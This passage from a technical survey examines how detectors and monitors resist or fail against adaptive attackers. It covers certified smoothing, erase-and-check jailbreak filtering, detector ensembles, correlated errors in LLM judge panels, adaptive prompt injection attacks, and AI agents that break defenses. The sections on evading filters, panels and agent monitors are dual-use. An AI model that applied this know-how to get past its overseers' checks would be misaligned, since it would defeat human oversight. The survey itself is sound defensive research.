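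Smoothing works better for watermarks than for other ways of detecting fakes. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used it to make the first image watermarks with certified protection against both removal and forgery. A developer can make a watermark strong enough to survive the noise that smoothing adds, though this somewhat reduces image quality. Someone looking for traces that a generator happened to leave can't strengthen them in this way. However, a certified watermark doesn't help against a forger whose generator doesn't add one.

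### Certificates for text

Text has no natural equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel, but a defense can remove words instead. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a version of this called erase-and-check. It protects a prompt filter from attackers who add distracting tokens to a harmful request. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end, the program erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original harmful request, so if the filter would have flagged that request on its own, the program will block the prompt whichever tokens the attacker adds, up to the limit of 20.

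This guarantee is easy to understand and needs only 21 checks, but each check can raise a false alarm. If the filter's false positive rate is 0.1%, the rate for the whole procedure could be as high as 2.1%, though it would usually be lower because the shortened prompts resemble each other. The number of checks also rises steeply if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, since there are 166,750 ways to remove up to three tokens from a 100-token prompt. The guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who rewords the request, because erasing tokens can't recover the original.

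Other methods smooth text by randomly masking words or replacing them with synonyms, and certify the verdict against a certain number of word changes. Delattre and colleagues extend this to filters that judge an image and its caption together, such as a meme that is hateful only in combination. They prove that separate certificates for the image and the caption don't guarantee the verdict when both are changed. In the earlier example, 99% of noisy copies got the right verdict and the image had a radius of 1.16. If an attacker changes a few words and the share falls to 70%, the verdict stays the same but the guaranteed radius for the image shrinks to 0.26. An attacker could therefore stay within each separate limit and still reverse the verdict.

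Delattre and colleagues calculated a single certificate that covers both kinds of change. They also tested a competing method that randomly deletes parts of the picture and the caption. It could not certify any of the memes whose picture and caption were harmful only in combination, because too few of the reduced versions still looked unsafe. The deletions were meant to protect the verdict but removed the evidence for it, as random changes also do to faint forensic traces.

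The same problem seems to affect a certificate for watermarked text. *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) represents a text by its word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the words, and by the order of the words. The detector adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings and shuffles words within groups of λ. The certified radius for the embeddings is again σΦ⁻¹(p). For word order, it is λ times the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts. With groups of ten and a probability of 99% for one verdict, the certificate covers an attacker moving words by a total of up to 9.8 places, enough for four swaps of neighboring words.

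Feng and colleagues state that the verdict holds if an attacker stays within both limits, but they calculate each limit as if the attacker used only that kind of change. Delattre and colleagues' argument implies that this isn't valid in general, so it is safer to rely on only one limit at a time. The embedding limit is also hard to interpret. It is a distance between lists of numbers inside a particular model, so a reader can't tell whether a paraphrase is within the limit by reading it.

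### Models that look at images and choose actions

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that take a picture and a written prompt and answer in text. Attackers can alter the picture so that the model complies with a harmful prompt it would otherwise refuse. Seferis and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, run the model on many noisy copies of the picture, and have another language model label each answer as harmful or harmless. Because there are only two labels, the usual smoothing formula applies. The certificate covers the labels, so it guarantees safe answers only if the labelling model judges them correctly.

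Their tests used LLaVA 1.6, an openly available model, and a noise level of σ = 0.5. With 100 noisy copies of a picture, the average radius was about half the average with 10,000. On four graphics processors, up to 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. This is practical for some uses, though the short times depend on running many copies in parallel. Smoothing can't make an unsafe model safe. For one of the harmful prompts, LLaVA mostly complied regardless of the noise, so there was no refusal to certify.

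Seferis and colleagues also propose smoothing for robots with a short list of possible commands, such as moving forward or opening a gripper. Each command counts as a class, and the certificate guarantees that small changes to the camera image won't alter which command gets the most votes. The certificate would not show that a monitor reviewing the robot's commands can recognize a harmful one.

### What a certificate for an agent's actions would have to cover

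To certify a monitor of an AI agent, a developer would first have to specify which changes to the agent's actions the certificate covers. For images, the distance between pixel values is a reasonable starting point, because a very small change leaves the picture looking the same and just as useful to a forger. Sequences of actions have no agreed measure of distance with this property.

Counting changed words is a poor way to define what a certificate covers. A command to delete a folder of old backups may differ in one word from a command to delete the only good copy. Since the monitor should give these commands different verdicts, it can't certify both against a one-word change. An agent could also change nearly every word of a harmful program, with different names, a different order of steps and even a different programming language, and the program would still do the same damage. A certificate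 would have to cover the rewritten program too.

The developer could instead measure distance by effects and treat two sequences as close if they leave the computer in nearly the same state. This is closer to what matters, but someone has to work out the effects, including those that appear later or on other people's machines. A monitor with that information could assess the harm directly and would have less need for a certificate.

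A developer might get around this problem with a probe by adding Gaussian noise to the activations it reads. The certificate would then cover every set of activations within a radius R. But nobody knows which rewordings of a request keep the activations within R, or how far additional training could move them. Feng and colleagues' certificate for embeddings is likewise defined by a distance in a model rather than by a change that a person would recognize.

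A narrower guarantee might be possible. Suppose an agent's log has 200 actions, and three of them together do harm while the rest are padding. As in erase-and-check, the monitor could examine every set of three actions separately. If it flags the harmful set, no amount of padding can hide those actions. But there are 1,313,400 such sets. Even at a false positive rate of 0.001% per set, the monitor would raise about 13 false alarms on every harmless log of that length.

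## Combining several detectors

Adversarial training and certificates are meant to make a single detector harder to evade. A developer can also run several detectors on each item and hope that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on how often they all miss the same items.

### How shared errors weaken a combination

Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of fakes. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same fake only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But if half of each detector's misses fall in a blind spot that all three share, such as heavily compressed pictures, then all three miss the same fake about 5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot wouldn't bring the rate below 5%.

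The developer also has to decide how many detectors must raise an alarm before the system flags an item. The table assumes that each detector has a false positive rate of 1% and that false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Fakes missed if errors are independent | Fakes missed with the shared blind spot | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Flag if any of the three raises an alarm | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
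| Flag if at least two raise an alarm | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two alarms does better than a single detector on both measures in the table, even with the blind spot. But the table describes ordinary fakes. An attacker who knows about the blind spot will put every fake in it, and none of these rules will catch them.

Flagging an item when any detector raises an alarm also increases false positives. With three detectors, the developer has to lower each one's false positive rate to about 0.33% to bring the combined rate back to 1%. A detector with the bell-curve scores described earlier and an AUC of 0.95 catches half of all fakes at a 1% false positive rate, but only 35% at 0.33%. Three such detectors together catch about 73% if their misses are independent. If they all miss the same fakes, they catch 35%, which is worse than using one detector alone at 1%.

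For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of fakes that both miss depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two detectors each have a miss rate of 10%, both miss 1% of the time when ρ is 0 and 3.7% when ρ is 0.3. In the blind-spot example, ρ is about 0.47 for each pair. For larger groups, pairwise correlations can be misleading. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, pairwise correlations understated how often all the models failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

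### Attacks on combined defenses

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations that protected classifiers of small photographs or handwritten digits, assuming that the attacker knew everything about the defense.

One combination used three existing tools for detecting adversarial attacks and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. The attack followed the gradient of the highest of the three scores. Fooling the classifier took an average distortion of 0.11 without the tools and 0.18 with all three, on the same measure that Carlini and Farid used. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers, a distortion of 0.18 changes each number by less than one brightness step.

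One of the three detectors missed more than 90% of the attacks prepared on either of the others, so it added little protection against them. Attacks prepared on that detector fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. But an attacker who targeted all three at once could still find a change that fooled them all and was too small to see.

The other two combinations used parts designed to complement each other. Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the results differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at recognizing attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The adaptive attack by He and colleagues succeeded on every picture they tried. For the photographs, it needed an average distortion of 0.60, compared with 0.95 for an attack on colour reduction alone. The attack on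 colour reduction probably needed more distortion only because its search was less efficient.

The remaining defense used one general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on some of the categories. The attack made all the relevant classifiers give the same wrong answer. It needed 81% more distortion than an attack on one undefended classifier, but again it always succeeded.

### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

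A more recent defense combines many predictions within one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" gives an image classifier copies of a picture at several resolutions, with random noise added. The classifier makes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers. For each category, it rescales the layers' scores and keeps the third highest, so that no single layer can determine the result.

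Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed that under attack the classifier still correctly labelled 72% of images in CIFAR-10 and 48% in CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They had also run an attack that started from a blank image and had no limit on the changes, and it produced recognizable features of the target category, such as a cat. Attacks on robust classifiers often produce such features, so the result looked like further evidence of robustness.

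Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its public code and plotted how the classifier's loss changed around an image. The surface was full of spikes, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to finding a change that would fool the classifier, a problem known as gradient masking. They also tested the original attack by retraining the last layer so that every image definitely had such a change nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find one in the original classifier is poor evidence that none exists.

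They then built a stronger attack from existing techniques. It averaged over the random noise and took more steps, and they developed it against a version of the network that took a plain average of the layers' predictions.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, used in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
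| The same, practised on the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The full attack | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The tests used only 100 images from each collection, and the original paper's 72% came from larger models that weren't public. Still, most of the claimed robustness disappeared. Fort discovered that a bug in the first version of the evaluation had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version.

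### Training detectors to differ

Developers have also tried to train ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are combined) so that each model has different weaknesses. One method penalizes the models during training if their gradients point in similar directions. A small change to the input that fools one model should then have little effect on the others.

*TRS* (2021) explains why giving the models different gradients isn't enough. A gradient only describes how a model responds to very small changes to an image. The boundaries where two models change their verdicts can zigzag so that they run at right angles to each other almost everywhere but still lie close together, and one small change to the image can then cross both. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only to have different gradients classified 0% of images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack, even when the attacker could change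 each pixel value by only about 2.6 brightness steps.

The TRS method adds a second penalty, for steep gradients anywhere near a training image. This makes the models smoother, so the gradient at one point better describes how a model behaves in the area around it. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 50.5%, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE, the best earlier method in the comparison. When the attacker could make changes twice as large, accuracy fell to 15.1% for TRS and 10.5% for DVERGE. Some of TRS's gain may come from making each model harder to fool individually, since its training resembles adversarial training.

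### Giving each detector different evidence

The most encouraging result comes from detectors that use entirely separate evidence. In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) noticed that image generators leave traces across the whole frequency spectrum. A network could still detect fakes well from a random 6% of an image's frequency components, but not from a random 6% of its pixels.

D4 uses the discrete cosine transform to convert each picture into frequencies, which it divides among four networks. Some frequencies are easier for an attacker to exploit than others, so the developers first rank them by how much they contribute to a trial attack. They then assign the ranked frequencies to the networks in turn, so that no network is much weaker than the rest. Each network receives zeros in place of the frequencies it wasn't assigned. All four go through adversarial training, and the system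 combines their votes.

The theory counts the directions in which an attacker can usefully change an image. Suppose the attacker has to lower one network's score by γ with a change of size at most ε, and the network's gradient is g. The largest possible number of useful directions at right angles to one another is

k = ε²‖g‖² / γ².

The number is limited because each useful direction must account for at least γ²/ε² of the gradient's squared length, ‖g‖². Now suppose that n networks read separate frequencies and the system flags an image if any of them does. A useful direction has to lower all n scores, by a total of nγ. Because the gradients don't overlap, their combined squared length is n‖g‖². The number of directions is therefore

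k = ε² · n‖g‖² / (nγ)² = ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²),

which is smaller by a factor of n. If one network has 100 useful directions, four together have 25, so an attacker working by trial and error is less likely to find one.

This assumes that the networks are equally hard to fool and that their scores behave like weighted sums for small changes. It also compares the four networks with one of the four, rather than with a single network that reads the whole spectrum. If the scores were weighted sums, one detector that added them would leave just as few useful directions. D4's advantage in practice probably comes from how the networks learn. Splitting the spectrum among four networks makes them use evidence from all over it, whereas a single network that reads the whole spectrum can rely on a few fragile frequencies.

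Hooda and colleagues tested D4 on fake bedroom pictures from a diffusion model. They ran six query attacks that use only the detector's verdicts, with 50,000 queries per attack. They estimate that this many queries would cost $50 to $75 on a commercial service. EnsembleDet and ARDD are earlier ensembles of three networks with different architectures. ARDD-AT also uses adversarial training. The table gives average precision without an attack and the success rate of each attack on 100 images. Average precision summarizes the share of flagged images that are fake across thresholds.

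| Measure or attack | EnsembleDet | ARDD | ARDD-AT | One network with the whole spectrum | D4 with four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, no attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| Success of SurFree | 100% | 100% | 91% | 93% | 28% |
| Success of HSJA | 100% | 100% | 23% | 11% | 3% |
| Success of QEBA | 100% | 100% | 97% | 53% | 2% |
| Success of Triangle | 77% | 99% | 18% | 51% | 0% |
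| Success of Boundary | 100% | 90% | 19% | 6% | 8% |
| Success of SignOPT | 100% | 100% | 43% | 10% | 8% |

Every other detector failed more than 90% of the time against at least one attack, but no attack succeeded more than 28% of the time against D4. An attacker who tried all six attacks on each image would do somewhat better, but couldn't succeed on more than 49% of images.

Seo and colleagues note that attacks often transfer poorly between convolutional networks and vision transformers, and ARDD-AT contains both. Poor transfer protects an ensemble only against an attacker who practises on a substitute model. An attacker who can query the whole ensemble sees its combined verdict and can search directly for a change that gets past enough of its members, which may explain the earlier ensembles' poor results.

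D4 also resisted attacks when retrained on images from two other diffusion models. The most successful attack had a success rate of 15% for one model and 0% for the other. When Hooda and colleagues trained D4 on images of bedrooms and tested it on faces, the SurFree attack still succeeded at most 28% of the time, although D4's average precision fell to 78% for one of the three generators.

It worked much less well on unfamiliar kinds of generator. Average precision on images from ProGAN was only 59%. Adding the detector that Carlini and Farid had attacked, which was trained on ProGAN, raised this to 100% but also raised the attack success rate on those images from 28% to 63%. A likely reason is that many of these fakes were recognized only by the added detector, so an attacker had to fool just that one.

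Robustness also reduces performance on ordinary images. D4's average precision was 93%, compared with 98% for the single network, and adding a little noise to the pictures lowered D4's score to 78%. Average precision, like AUC, is a poor guide to how many fakes a detector catches at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where the loss could be larger.

Hooda and colleagues left white-box attacks for future work. Their formula suggests that such an attacker would have a much easier time, because one useful direction is enough and the gradient helps to find it. With k set to 1, the smallest sufficient change grows with the square root of n, so four networks would only double the distortion needed. D4 also depends on redundant traces, which a future generator might not leave. Independent attacks on D4 are hard to find, perhaps only because few people have tried.

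### A secret choice of features

A defender can also keep secret which measurements a detector uses. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) starts with 686 of the SPAM measurements described earlier, which capture how neighboring pixels relate. It trains a detector on a random subset of them and assumes that the attacker knows everything except which ones were chosen. There are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 of the 686, so the choice works somewhat like a secret key.

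An attacker who doesn't know which 20 of the 686 measurements a detector uses can instead attack a detector that uses all of them. Only part of the resulting change then affects those 20, and it may be too small to alter the verdict. The change may also point in the wrong direction. Because measurements of neighboring pixels depend on each other, the best direction for fooling the full detector can differ greatly from the best direction for fooling the small one. In simulations, the two directions were sometimes almost at right angles, and then a stronger attack hardly helped.

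Chen and colleagues tested this on detectors of median filtering and detectors of one method of increasing contrast. Attacks on the full detectors always succeeded. When the real detector used 20 random measurements, the same altered pictures passed 36% to 55% of the time for contrast and 29% to 59% for median filtering, depending on the attack's strength. Without an attack, these smaller detectors missed at most 1.3% of processed pictures and raised almost no false alarms.

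In another test, the attacker trained 50 or 100 detectors on different random subsets and attacked their average. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector, so averaging gave the attacker no great advantage. The main limitation is that Chen and colleagues didn't let the attacker query the detector. An attacker with enough queries could learn which measurements affect the verdict, much as Lowd and Meek's method finds the most important features of a spam filter.

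### Panels of language models

Developers who use language models as judges sometimes ask several models and take a majority vote. This helps most if the models make different mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same ones. The study compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

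Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. On yes-or-no questions, it is 82% for two models that are each right 90% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% of questions, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. They warn that this could undermine juries of models, because judges may share more mistakes as those mistakes become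 harder for people to find.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel loses in this way. The nine judges came from seven model families and had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member did better than the panel, with 84.2% against 77.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements,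 since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included contested items.

Legal questions with set answers gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When most of the models choose the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong even if another model is right.

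Choosing judges from different companies does little to keep them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested how often two models both accepted a false claim, using 15 models and five collections of claims. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

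Probes, which read a model's activations instead of text, didn't make more independent errors either. Two probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for two models answering in text, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the text models' errors. This comparison doesn't show how much a probe would add to a judge that reads text, which is the combination many developers use.

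All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can look for items that every judge gets wrong. Simulating monitors with random errors would therefore overstate the protection a panel gives. A developer needs to measure how often items optimized against the whole panel get past every judge.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The developer gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate questions. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Models trained to answer consistently mostly make this kind of error, so they could pass the check almost every time and still share many mistakes.

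## Repeated rounds of attack and defense

Most of the experiments described so far stop after one or two moves, and the side that moved last usually looks stronger. Serrano and colleagues' retrained deepfake detectors, for example, faced only attacks prepared against the old versions. In real use, both sides keep moving, so the outcome depends on who moves last, how often each side can move and how much effort each move takes.

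### A spam filter that expects the spammer's reply

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter each gain and lose points. In the experiments, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and usually loses one point for each word added or replaced, so changing more than about 20 words isn't worthwhile. The filter gains one point for each correct verdict and loses one for each spam message it misses. For blocking a legitimate message, it loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment.

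The ordinary filter in this game gives each word a weight,

log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ),

and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer knows all the weights and makes the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If the spammer can only add words, this means adding the most innocent-looking ones first.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that works backwards from this strategy. Given a message x′, it considers every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

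P(x′ | spam, after the attack) = Σ P(x | spam).

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message that barely passes the ordinary filter thanks to a few innocent words now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would look the same.

They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 points.

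| What the spammer could do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expected the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add about 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add about 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace about 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer could only add text, a filter built to account for the attack almost completely cancelled its effect. This filter also blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

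These results depend on each side knowing a great deal about the other. Lowd and Meek, whose query method lets an attacker learn about a filter by testing it, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. The filter relies on equally demanding assumptions about the spammer. It works well against a spammer who makes only the smallest change needed to get through, but a less careful one could beat it by accident. By its formula, the filter would pass a message to which the spammer had added several more innocent words than necessary. It would also pass a lot of undisguised spam, because the formula assumes that a spammer who could have disguised a message would have done so. The same assumption is why the filter blocked fewer legitimate messages.

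Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a substitute filter on the real filter's verdicts and attacked the substitute. When the spammer could only add words, the two sides never settled. The added words became signs of spam, so the spammer switched to others. Once the original words had disappeared from spam, they began to look legitimate again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's average score alternated between two values, though in every round it did better than a filter that ignored the spammer. The cycle probably arose partly because each new model learned only from the latest round of messages. Keeping old attacks in the training data might prevent it.

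### A forger and an investigator who each choose a strength

*Forensics vs. Anti-Forensics* (Stamm, Lin and Liu, 2012) studies a game that reaches an equilibrium. A forger deletes frames from a video, perhaps to remove a person who walked past, and an investigator tries to detect the deletion.

Video compression divides a video into groups of frames. It stores most frames as predictions from their neighbors, using estimates of how each part of the picture has moved, plus a correction for the prediction error. If someone deletes frames and compresses the video again, the new groups contain frames from two old ones, and the prediction error jumps at regular intervals. An investigator can look for these jumps, but the forger can hide them by storing slightly wrong motion estimates, which raise the error in the other frames too. The investigator can then recalculate the motion and compare it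 with the stored estimates.

The forger therefore chooses how strongly to hide the deletion, from k = 0 (not at all) to k = 1 (completely). Stronger hiding makes the deletion harder to detect but the hiding easier to detect. The investigator has a fixed total false positive rate to divide between the two tests, and allots a part η of it to the test for deletion. If U(k, η) is the probability that at least one test flags a forgery, the investigator's best guaranteed result is

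max over η of [ min over k of U(k, η) ].

At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

In *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics*, Stamm (2012) used experiments on 36 videos to calculate the equilibrium between forger and investigator. At a total false positive rate of 8.3%, the forger's best hiding strength was 0.4, and the investigator caught only 38.9% of forgeries. Each test alone had done better at the same false positive rate, so partial hiding served the forger better than no hiding or full hiding. The investigator did best by assigning the entire false positive rate to the test for hiding, because the test for deletion failed quickly as the hiding got stronger. If the investigator could accept a false positive rate above about 15%, the detection rate rose to at least 85%.

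With 36 videos, a single false alarm is 2.8% of the total, so this experiment can't show what would happen at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The trend suggests that the forger would do very well.

Stamm's game also assumes that both sides know how well every combination of choices works. It does not penalize the forger for distortion, because Stamm found that hiding caused almost no visible distortion, whereas Barni and Tondi's attacker has a strict distortion limit. Most importantly, each side in Stamm's game has a fixed set of techniques and can only adjust how it uses them. In the exchange over JPEG traces, the advantage shifted when someone invented a new attack or test, which an equilibrium between existing techniques cannot predict.

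### Defenses that looked strong until someone adapted

New attacks have often overturned published results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Each was published as a defense against an attacker who had the classifier's parameters. Seven relied on masked gradients, as "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" later did. Small changes to an image could still fool the classifier, but an attacker could no longer find them by following the gradient.

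A defense can mask gradients in several ways. It may round the pixel values, so a small change to the input either has no effect or makes the score jump. It may process each image randomly, so the gradient differs every time. Or it may pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. Athalye and colleagues got around rounding by replacing it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, around randomness by averaging over it, and around long chains by restating the problem so that they no longer needed the chain's gradient.

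These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defenses, whose classifiers then labeled only 0% to 9% of images correctly. These figures exclude any adversarial training the designers had added. The seventh classifier, for handwritten digits, still labeled 55% correctly. The two defenses that didn't mask gradients were forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on small photographs, and the other kept 15% even though the attacker could make changes only half as large.

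Masked gradients often produce odd test results. For example, an attack with many gradient steps should beat an attack with one, and an attacker who has the parameters should beat one who doesn't. If either result is reversed, the stronger attack has probably got stuck. An attack's success rate should also reach 100% when the attacker can change the image without limit. Designers began to use a list of five such signs as a test that their defenses had to pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defense can show none of the signs and still seem strong only because its gradients are masked.

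Later designers tested their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but this was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defenses whose designers had attempted such tests. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Designers are poorly placed to run these tests because they have a reason to stop once a few attacks have failed, even though an outsider needs only one that works.

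The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve defenses against adaptive attackers with large budgets. The attackers got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the original papers for most of these defenses had reported rates near zero.

Adversarial training has held up better than most defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in tests, but hard to apply to large models, ineffective against kinds of change absent from its training, and harmful to accuracy on ordinary images. Several of the forensic defenses described earlier, including D4 and Fatima and colleagues' randomized detector, haven't yet been tested in a comparable way, so their results are best treated as provisional.

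Attacks on AI agents went through several rounds in little more than a year. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by mid-2025 the older attacks no longer worked on new leading models. That autumn, adaptive attacks got past the defenses. By autumn 2026, attacks that people had devised in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time when researchers reused them on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these attacks were ready-made and had not been adapted to the newer models. Most researchers don't release their adaptive attack programs, for fear of misuse, so others can't easily check whether the new models would also resist attacks adapted to them.

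### AI models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each attack must be adjusted to a specific defense. If that were still true, the shortage of experts would limit how fast attackers could respond to new defenses.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can do this work unaided. An agent receives a description of a defense for image classifiers, usually the published paper, along with its code. It must then write a program that produces images the defended classifier gets wrong. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, which are published defenses rewritten to be easy to analyze.

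| Attacker | Exercise versions broken | Real versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The models evidently understood many of the attacks but struggled to apply them to messy research code. Published attacks had already broken some of the defenses, and the models might have seen those attacks in training. Any such exposure probably didn't help much, because Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the attack paper hardly improved its results. They also caution that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them, so breaking one in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original was weak.

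Current models can probably do much better than 37%. Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses as the older Sonnet 3.5, and the benchmark's online results, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no models from 2026. The closest recent evidence is *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents used trial and error to improve algorithms for attacking language models. The resulting algorithms outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with. *Claudini* argues that any new defense should have to survive at least this kind of automated search before anyone believes it is robust.

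Automation reduces the work of both attacking and defending a detector. A developer can have agents attack a new detector overnight and fix the weaknesses they find before releasing it, which was impractical when each test took an expert weeks. But an attacker can also use agents to look for weaknesses after the release, when the developer has to issue an update to fix them.

### What retries do to a miss rate

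How much protection a detector that misses 5% of fakes gives can depend heavily on what happens after it catches one. For now, we assume that its misses are independent.

- If the forger can try 20 times at no cost, the chance that at least one fake gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.
- If the first detection ends the contest, the forger's chance of getting a fake through on the first attempt stays at 5%.
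- If the forger needs three undetected steps in a row and can't start again, the chance is 0.05³ = 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

The last figure assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. If one disguise works on all three steps or on none, the chance goes back up to 5%. Retrying each step separately helps the attacker even more. With 20 attempts at each step and no penalty for failure, the chance of completing all three is 0.64³ ≈ 26%.

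Retries may not be independent either. A forger who submits the same file to the same detector 20 times gets the same verdict each time. A forger who learns from each attempt, as in the query attacks described earlier, can have a much higher chance of success than 64%.

Ending the contest at the first detection would also penalize some honest users, because detectors raise false alarms. Suppose a service closes an account after a set number of alarms, and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares an attacker who keeps trying until the account closes with an honest user who submits 1,000 harmless items.

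| Alarms before the account closes | Chance that the attacker gets something through | Chance that the honest user loses the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 64% | Practically zero |

None of these rules is good for both the service and its users. The service could have a person review each alarm before acting on it. This would protect honest users under the strictest rule, but only if there were few enough alarms to review.

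An attacker who loses an account may also open another. If each attempt costs c and the miss rate is m, a success costs c/m on average. If each attempt requires a $10 account and the miss rate is 5%, a success costs $200. Lowering the miss rate to 1% would raise that to $1,000, as would raising the price of an account to $50. A spammer who earns a few cents per message would give up in either case, but a forger hoping to steal $100,000 would not.

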